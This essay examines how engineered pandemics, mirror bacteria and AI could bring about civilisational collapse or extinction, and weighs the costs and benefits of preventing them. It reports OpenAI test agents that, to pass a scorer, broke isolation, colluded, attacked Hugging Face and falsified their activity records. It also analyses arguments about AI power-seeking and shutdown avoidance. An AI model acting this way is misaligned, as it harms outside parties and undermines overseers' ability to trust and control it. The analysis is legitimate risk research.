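A disease could bring down civilisation even if hundreds of millions of people survived. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* doubts that biology threatens the species, but accepts that it could cause a major global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two routes to collapse that Gopal and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast and kill so many that food, water, power and policing break down. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. A crop disease could also cause collapse without infecting anyone, because the world depends so heavily on three grains.

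The wildfire scenario depends on how many people still go to work, and services can fail suddenly as that number drops. If a power station needs at least eight of its ten operators, and each has a 90% chance of turning up, it has enough staff on 93% of days. If fear and illness cut that chance to 70%, it has enough on only 38% of days. Power stations kept running during Covid-19, but Covid killed about 1% or fewer of the people it infected, so a power worker could reasonably decide to go in. Nobody knows what the same worker would do if the disease killed 50%.

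History gives some reassurance that civilisation can survive a very deadly epidemic. The plague of Justinian may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population in the sixth century, but the Byzantine Empire lasted another nine hundred years. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans, and England and France resumed their war within ten years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The Aztec and Inca states fell, but invaders were also attacking them, so disease was not the only cause.

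These societies were mostly farmers who could feed themselves. A modern city has a few days' food and depends on specialists whom nobody can replace in a week. But it also has vaccines, masks and a basic understanding of germs. Collapse after an engineered pandemic is therefore much more plausible than extinction, though we can only guess how deadly the disease would have to be. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that extinction, if it happened at all, would most plausibly involve disease combined with something else.

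### Mirror bacteria

The usual reasons for doubting extinction may not hold for one proposed organism, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, a property chemists call chirality. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. The difference matters because molecules have to fit together. Mirror-image glucose, for example, tastes sweet, but the body can't get energy from it.

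A mirror bacterium would be a bacterium with all of this reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to flip everything at once. Nobody has built one. A few scientists once wanted to, partly out of curiosity and partly because a mirror bacterium might manufacture mirror molecules, which make long-lasting drugs. Some received an American government grant for it in 2019, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had hoped to help create mirror life, later joined the warning against it.

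That warning came from 38 scientists, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. Most of them had begun as sceptics. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies, so the body might barely respond to a mirror bacterium.
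- Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them out. Mirror bacteria could get in the same way and then multiply unchecked.
- They wouldn't need special adaptations to each victim, so one strain might infect humans, other animals and plants.
- The viruses that kill bacteria in nature couldn't infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.
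- Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could find food in soil, in water and inside a host.

If all this is right, the bacteria would become a permanent part of the environment. Quarantine protected American Samoa from influenza because that virus needs people to carry it, but quarantine can't stop birds and seawater from carrying bacteria to an island. Natural selection wouldn't necessarily favour milder strains either, since a microbe that lives in the soil loses little when it kills its host. Hundreds of millions of people might survive the first wave of infection and then have to farm contaminated land.

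Medicine might help some of them. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects that only a few existing antibiotics would work, because most depend on the handedness of their targets. New drugs and vaccines should be possible, but treating every affected species isn't realistic. Adamala and colleagues don't trust built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error could make such a safeguard fail, and deliberately removing it would be far easier than building the first mirror bacterium.

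Most of this is inference, because the experiments involve separate molecules and the only direct way to test a whole mirror bacterium would be to make one. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" widespread lethal infections, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will happen. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist and one of those colleagues, told CNN that the risk of something bad happening was low but the consequences would be awful (Hunt, 2024, *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*).

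### Where scientists disagree about mirror life

Zhu (2025), who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are too far off to justify limits on basic research. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a very simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and is still years from success. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

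He also questions the danger, because bacteria contain complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on separate mirror molecules suggest. The biochemist Andrew Ellington said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that he expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. Even if nothing eats them, they may lose because they can't use most of the food around them.

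These are good objections, but they reduce the danger without eliminating it. To estimate its probability, scientists would need to test how immune systems and soil microbes respond to mirror molecules, which they can do without building an organism. Participants at a workshop in September 2025 asked for similar experiments. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records complaints that significant evidence was missing and a wide range of opinion about how the immune system would react.

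The practical dispute is about when to stop. Zhu suggests a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to build, so there would still be time to write rules. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think this kind of adaptive policy gives little protection. They expect few reliable warning signs and fear that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

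Zhu's plan works only if every route to a mirror cell passes through his checkpoint, and if there is enough time afterwards to agree on rules. Adamala and colleagues believe there may be another route, though Zhu says there isn't enough evidence that it would work. If the checkpoint left five years and an international treaty took ten, it would come too late. It seems safer to start on the treaty now, which wouldn't prevent anyone from doing the useful chemistry in the meantime.

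Another option is to forbid a particular component. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Ellington, despite his doubts about how well the bacteria would compete, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. That would be a sacrifice, because Zhu's group is trying to build one, and Zhu thinks it would greatly speed up the search for new drugs.

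There is far more agreement about the organism itself. BBC Science Focus quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying almost everyone considers it "a very, very bad idea". After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it wouldn't pose severe risks. The British government's science advice note *Mirror life* (2025) warns against banning useful work on molecules along with the organisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board called in March 2026 for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

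It is less clear whether anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria. The two scientists in Think Global Health wrote that, to their knowledge, all research with that aim had stopped. Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated that they aim to build a mirror cell, though those statements may date from before the warning. They add that a scientist might go ahead anyway because they reject the warning or trust the safeguards, and a government might do so because it imagines it could control mirror life as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit to not building mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start the race that everyone wants to avoid.

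Society would lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria, compared with giving up nuclear power or fertiliser. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without them. According to the technical report that Hunt describes, building one within a decade would take a coordinated effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Because the work is still so expensive, a fairly small number of governments and research funders could prevent it for now by refusing to pay for it.

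## Whether a single-minded AI could bring civilisation down

Some people fear AI more than engineered disease, in large part because a pathogen can't plan around countermeasures such as airport closures, but a sufficiently capable AI system might. This fear covers two different dangers, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

The first danger is a system with limited abilities that does harm through misuse or error. In 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a similar fault in software that warns of missile attacks could start a war. RAND, an American research organisation, expects misbehaving AI to become a permanent risk for businesses and governments, with effects ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage. The second danger is a system that can plan and act in many fields and pursues one objective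 so well that people can't stop it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) roughly distinguishes the two, as people who use AI as a weapon and systems that slip out of human control. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) also separates them, and adds large-scale social harms.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who warn of AI "doom" may mean either extinction or collapse. Older writing about the end of civilisation has the same ambiguity.

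### The argument in four premises

Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did most to develop the argument for the second danger. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. An objective that leaves out human interests gives them no weight.
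4. If the system is capable enough, it will succeed, and people will die as a result.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis and the second instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it would have a reason to acquire as many as it can. It would also have a reason to harm people, even without hating them, because they might interfere and because their bodies and farmland are material it could use.

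### A small worked example

Suppose an AI system controls a valley's water supply of 100 units a day, and its only objective is to grow as much food as possible. Food output is the square root of the water that goes to the fields, so each extra unit of water adds less food than the one before. The rest stays in the river, where people fish and get their drinking water, but nobody mentioned the river in the objective. The people actually value both, and their wellbeing is

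W = √w + √(100 − w)

where w is the water that goes to the fields. The best value for them is w = 50, which gives a wellbeing of 14.14.

| Most water the system can divert | Food | Water left in the river | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 7.7 | 40 | 14.1 |
| 90 units | 9.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 units | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The strongest system empties the river, even though the last ten units of water raise food output by only about 5%. The weakest system has the same objective but comes within 1% of the best possible result. Engineers who tested only the weakest system would probably be satisfied with it.

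They could add a rule that at least 20 units must stay in the river. This would protect the river, but the system might then pump out the groundwater, which nobody had mentioned either. Or they could ask for a fixed amount of food. Eight units of food take 64 units of water and leave 36 in the river. This works well unless the system also tries to be as certain as possible of reaching its target, which would give it a reason to store extra water against drought.

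The example assumes most of what it illustrates, namely that the system's only goal is food, that it pursues that goal as hard as it can, and that it competes with people for the same water. Critics of the argument mostly doubt that real AI systems would be like this.

### Can intelligence serve any goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could want nothing except paperclips. This is a fairly modest claim, and few critics say such a system is impossible, but it could still be very unlikely. Gallow mentions two doubts that he sets aside for the sake of argument. One is that a system might be able to play chess or manage someone's money without wanting anything at all. The other is that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires.

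How an AI is trained may also greatly affect the risk. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems that learn by imitating people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reject several scenarios in which part of such a system takes over the rest for its own ends. But developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't obviously extend to those agents.

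### Would most goals lead to a grab for power?

Gallow thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that power would be useful to an AI with the claim that it would be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

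To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. For any two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. When she has three or more options, some are likelier than others to be her favourite, and he finds three biases of this kind:

- She leans towards actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three actions, the chances that she picks each are 38%, 33% and 29%.
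- She leans towards keeping the desires she already has.
- She leans towards actions that give her more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her running might leave more to chance than shutting her down. He concludes that his results only weakly support Bostrom's fears.

The third bias worries people most. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Shutting down leads to one of them, and staying on lets Sia choose among the other nine. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will stay on 90% of the time. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a much more general theorem. Roughly, of all the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.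 They conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges this argument by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can move between but never leave. If there are ninety of these states and nine outcomes outside, the same counting method gives the system about a 91% chance of choosing Dreamland. So either AI safety is very easy, or counting outcomes is a bad way to predict what a system will do. The second seems much more likely, because a clever system would notice that the ninety states are practically the same.

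Thorstad also points out that an AI could find power useful without seeking enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He finds money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument has to show that many AI systems would want total and permanent control over humanity and would accept the harm to everyone else. Garrett more or less assumes this in his case for AI as the Great Filter.

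Other philosophers have challenged individual items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. Gallow reaches the opposite conclusion. Another paper, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and questions whether the standard accounts yield dangerous convergence.

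Together these objections seriously weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default for a randomly chosen goal. They are less reassuring about real systems, whose goals come from training rather than random selection. The danger also doesn't require most systems to seek power. If developers build 200 very capable systems and each has an independent 1% chance of seeking total control, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. That system would still have to defeat everyone else, possibly including the other 199 systems.

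### Would anyone build a system that gives people no weight?

The third premise is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about whether developers would ever give such an objective to a powerful system. In an example Thorstad quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

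Simple systems already make mistakes of this general kind. Researchers rewarded a simulated gardener for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was badly chosen. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but in places full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal that produced the same behaviour as the intended one during training but different behaviour later.

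Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal isn't a catastrophic one. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He also thinks modern language models understand instructions too well to behave like Russell's cancer researcher. When he put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

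The strongest answer comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training could give an AI the wrong goals even without a badly worded instruction. In their account, developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and invent calorie-free sweeteners. A system trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that merely resembled helpfulness in training, and a superintelligence could then find better ways to get it than by keeping people alive. It might still understand what its makers had wanted, so a chatbot that gives the right moral answers doesn't refute the book's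 argument.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI, concludes that the default path of AI development has "an unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne share some of the worry. They doubt that alignment, the effort to give AI systems human values, will be what saves humanity, partly because they think AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

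The comparison with evolution shows that training can go wrong in ways nobody would have guessed, but not that the resulting AI would have no concern for people. Most people who use contraception still love children, and a developer can check the results of training and try again, which evolution never did.

But a system that gives people's wellbeing a little weight may well leave them only slightly better off than one that gives it none. If the system in the valley gave the river a tenth of the weight it gave to food, it would leave about 1 unit of water out of 100. At half the weight, it would leave 20. The exact figures depend on the formula I chose for wellbeing.

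### Would people be unable to stop it?

Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict how a superintelligence would win, just as an amateur can predict losing to a chess program but not the moves it will play. They also think humanity gets only one attempt. Engineers can test their methods on weaker systems, but the first system strong enough to kill everyone is also the first real test of those methods at that level. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. The valley has the same problem, because the weak system's behaviour doesn't reveal the danger of the strong one.

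A chess program that easily beats an amateur in a normal game will lose if the amateur starts with enough extra pieces. An AI would start with no army or power stations of its own, and its intelligence would have to make up for that. How far intelligence can overcome such a disadvantage is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a single-minded AI couldn't bring civilisation down quickly. They distinguish between an AI's capability and its power, and expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis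 that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

They think a single-minded AI would fail long before it became dangerous. Nobody would give a system control of a hospital until it had proved reliable in less important work, and a system that took instructions as literally as Russell's cancer researcher would have failed much earlier. They take more seriously the possibility that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they see this as an engineering problem. People can also limit a machine whatever its goals are, by restricting its access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous equipment.

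This position is strong because it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of machine values. But it relies on organisations being patient, and RAND's paper on misbehaving AI reports that governments, including the US government, are rapidly putting AI into systems ranging from administration to national defence. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a system that escapes from its developer's laboratory, where it already has powerful computers without any customer having to trust it first.

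### What RAND found

Another RAND team examined the fourth premise directly in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study on what each scenario would require.

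| Scenario | What it would take | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A government lets AI into its nuclear decisions, or an AI deceives leaders or gains control of weapons without permission | A cataclysm, but no plausible way to kill everyone |
| Engineered pathogens | An AI gets pathogens designed, produced and released, then finds and kills isolated survivors | The team can't rule out extinction |
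| Deliberate heating of the planet | An AI arranges the manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases and hides what it is doing | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would bring it about |

An AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it are dead. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose the benefits.

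The heating scenario would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was illegally producing CFC-11, a banned CFC, and traced much of it to eastern China. The extra emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. If an AI secretly stockpiled 300 million tonnes of greenhouse gas over twenty years and 0.1% of it leaked, the leak would average 15,000 tonnes a year. Similar monitoring would have a good chance of detecting that long before the stockpile was complete.

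RAND's first requirement is less of an obstacle than it seems. A single-minded AI could aim to kill everyone as a step towards another goal, just as a farmer might clear a wood to grow wheat without having anything against trees. Vermeer is probably right that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but such an AI would be acting deliberately.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, also objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI might similarly need only to take control, and could then take as long as it liked to wipe out humanity. This is a good point about what victory requires, but the example is a poor guide to how easily an AI could win, because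 the Germans already had an army in the country. One reader complained that the reply offered no concrete example of how an AI would do it.

RAND's results are much less reassuring about civilisational collapse, which the team deliberately excluded because they were interested only in human extinction. A nuclear war that an AI started by deceiving a government would destroy much of civilisation whether or not anyone survived. The Observatory notes in its reply that RAND's team considered that kind of deception a serious risk.

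### The Hugging Face incident

The best recent evidence about how capable AI systems behave comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives the findings of three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

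OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on another company. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks with no solution, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to get round that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented one.

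This is a modest real example of the second premise. Nobody gave the agents the goal of breaking into Hugging Face, but information about the scorer was useful to any agent whose goal was to pass. The incident also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, which he published a month earlier. GPT-4o gave the right answer to a hypothetical question, whereas some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

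The agents weren't simply single-minded, however. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. At least one refused to take part after concluding the activity was malicious, and a reader in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted its name recorded so people could honour it. The cooperation is worrying for a different reason, because many people hope that separate AI systems would keep one another in check, and here hundreds of them worked together without anyone asking them to.

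METR's account has limits. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to read it, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. No one outside OpenAI knows the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

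Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the agents escaped their isolation and kept up the attack for days. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this happened during a test, that the damage was limited, and that improving the isolation is ordinary engineering. Both readings are reasonable. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get.

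### What the agents lacked

By RAND's four requirements, these agents were far from able to end civilisation. They were trying to pass a test, which is a limited goal, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to harm humanity. They also controlled no weapons, factories or power stations.

The agents came closest on deception. They did a lot of research into falsifying the records of their own activity, and they successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, though always on a small scale. This is far short of deceiving governments for years about a secret project, but people rely on such records to find out what an AI has done.

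The agents were weakest on the last requirement because they ran on computers that people owned and maintained. An AI that killed its maintainers would soon lose its electricity. A single-minded AI that could plan well would foresee this, so it would have a reason to keep civilisation going until machines could do its maintainers' work. A less capable AI might not foresee it, and neither might a person misusing one. For now, the first danger, misuse or error, therefore seems the more likely way for AI to cause a collapse.

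That would change if robots could replace the maintainers. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Those robots would still need spare parts and new chips, which currently take mines, factories and a great many people to make.

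## Why steer: the reasons and what they depend on

Steering technology means deliberately influencing which inventions people develop, in what order and with what safeguards. It costs money and can delay useful inventions, so it needs a justification. Some justifications consider only the interests of people alive today. Others include the interests of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, and these support much larger claims.

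### Reasons that need no special ethics

Nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee new dangers and pay for protection in advance. They can still learn something from near misses, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis. But waiting for proof is a much worse policy for extinction than for plane crashes, where investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can fix the cause. This is a reason to act early, though it doesn't determine how much to spend.

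Even a small cut in extinction risk matters because about 8.2 billion people are alive today. A measure that lowers the near-term risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 820,000 deaths on average (0.0001 × 8.2 billion). Each person's chance of dying falls by 1 in 10,000, which is slightly less than an American's chance of dying on the road in a year.

Other measures save lives too, so the price matters. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria. If charities could keep saving lives at that price, saving 820,000 people would cost about $4.1 billion. Someone who only wants to save as many living people as possible should then choose the extinction measure if it costs less than that, and bed nets if it costs more.

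### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider only events that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to calculate at least a 17% chance of such an event within a hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event during the next ten years.

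They then propose a ten-year American programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, AI safety research and a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

American agencies put a value on safety by studying what people will pay for it, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. That is the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, and Shulman and Thornley use it as follows:

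- At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so a 0.1-point cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit may come ten years after the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore passes the test even if we ignore benefits to foreigners and future generations. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about twenty times the cost.

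The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and don't defend it in detail. It is about a twentieth of the risk they start from. If the true risk were ten times lower and the programme still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, or about $160 billion with the higher value per life and the lower discount rate. Both are well below the programme's $400 billion cost, so someone who rejects Ord's estimates can reasonably reject the programme as a whole.

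The pandemic measures are harder to reject because their value can be estimated without forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

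A programme can pass an American cost-benefit test without being the cheapest way to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about five million deaths worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is far below the test's figure of $7 million per life, but sixteen times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

One reason the government hasn't paid for the programme, despite its good value, is that safety from extinction is a public good, which protects people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden but gets a tiny share of the benefit. Countries face a similar problem. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so most of the lives it saved would be foreign. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut in risk would fail the cautious American test, but it could easily be worthwhile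 for a group of countries that shared the bill.

### The argument from future generations

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the first would leave 82 million survivors, so the second would kill only about 1% more people. Parfit still thought the second war was many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

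Bostrom later quantified this idea. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. He inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice*, and adds that people alive today owe it to earlier generations not to waste what those generations built.

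The argument from future lives has five premises:

- If there is no catastrophe, a great many people will live in the future.
- Their lives will be good on the whole.
- Other things being equal, it is better if more good lives are lived.
- People today can change the chance that those lives happen.
- A small chance of an enormous benefit is worth the benefit multiplied by the chance.

Many people reject the third premise. They want existing people to be happy, but they see no loss in a happy person never being born, since there is nobody to suffer it. Opinion seems to depend on what people have in mind. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

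Shulman and Thornley also think the argument would justify policies too extreme for a democracy to adopt. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a policy certain to kill fifty million people would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. A government might also abolish pensions to pay for underground colonies whose residents never come out, but voters would remove any government that tried this.

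### Why a dangerous future is worth less

One might expect a high risk of extinction to make steering more valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that it often does the opposite. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

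Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. Humanity is certain to survive this century, so the total rises to v/r. The gain is

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

which is exactly one century's worth, whatever r is. If r is 20%, the value rises from 4v to 5v, and if r is 1%, it rises from 99v to 100v. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

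One century of human life is still worth a lot. If v is ten billion lives and r is one in six, cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points saves six million lives on average, about seven times the 820,000 saved if we count only people alive today. The model therefore eliminates Bostrom's astronomical numbers, but anyone who accepts his premises would still have a strong reason to act.

The "three mistakes" paper applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is less modest than it sounds, because it refers to the chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about 2 in a million, which is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six. Thorstad adds that people today can do little about the risk in distant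 centuries.

He also criticises estimates that treat one danger as if it were the only one. A society that avoids an engineered plague may still be destroyed by a nuclear war fifty years later. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to remove 1% of the biological risk. In their most favourable case, it was about 13 cents. The cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, and to $250 if the money lowers the risk only in the present century. Governments would still consider that cheap, but the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of biological risk, the corrected cost is between $35,000 and $3.1 million.

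Thorstad's third complaint is that Bostrom and others count how many people a place could support rather than how many are likely to live there. Birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries. In one projection, fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Calling this a mistake seems too strong, since nobody can reliably forecast birth rates for centuries, and Thorstad accepts that the projections may be wrong. But anyone who uses a figure like 10^16 future people should explain why people would have enough children to reach it.

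### The time of perils

Thorstad's first two corrections matter much less if humanity is living through a time of perils and later centuries will be far safer than this one.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect a future worth 10,000v, including the present century. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting that future from five in six to certainty, so the gain is

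1/6 × 10,000v ≈ 1,667v

The gain depends heavily on how safe later centuries are:

| Risk in each later century | Gain from removing this century's 1 in 6 risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1v |
| 1 in 100 | 17v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667v |

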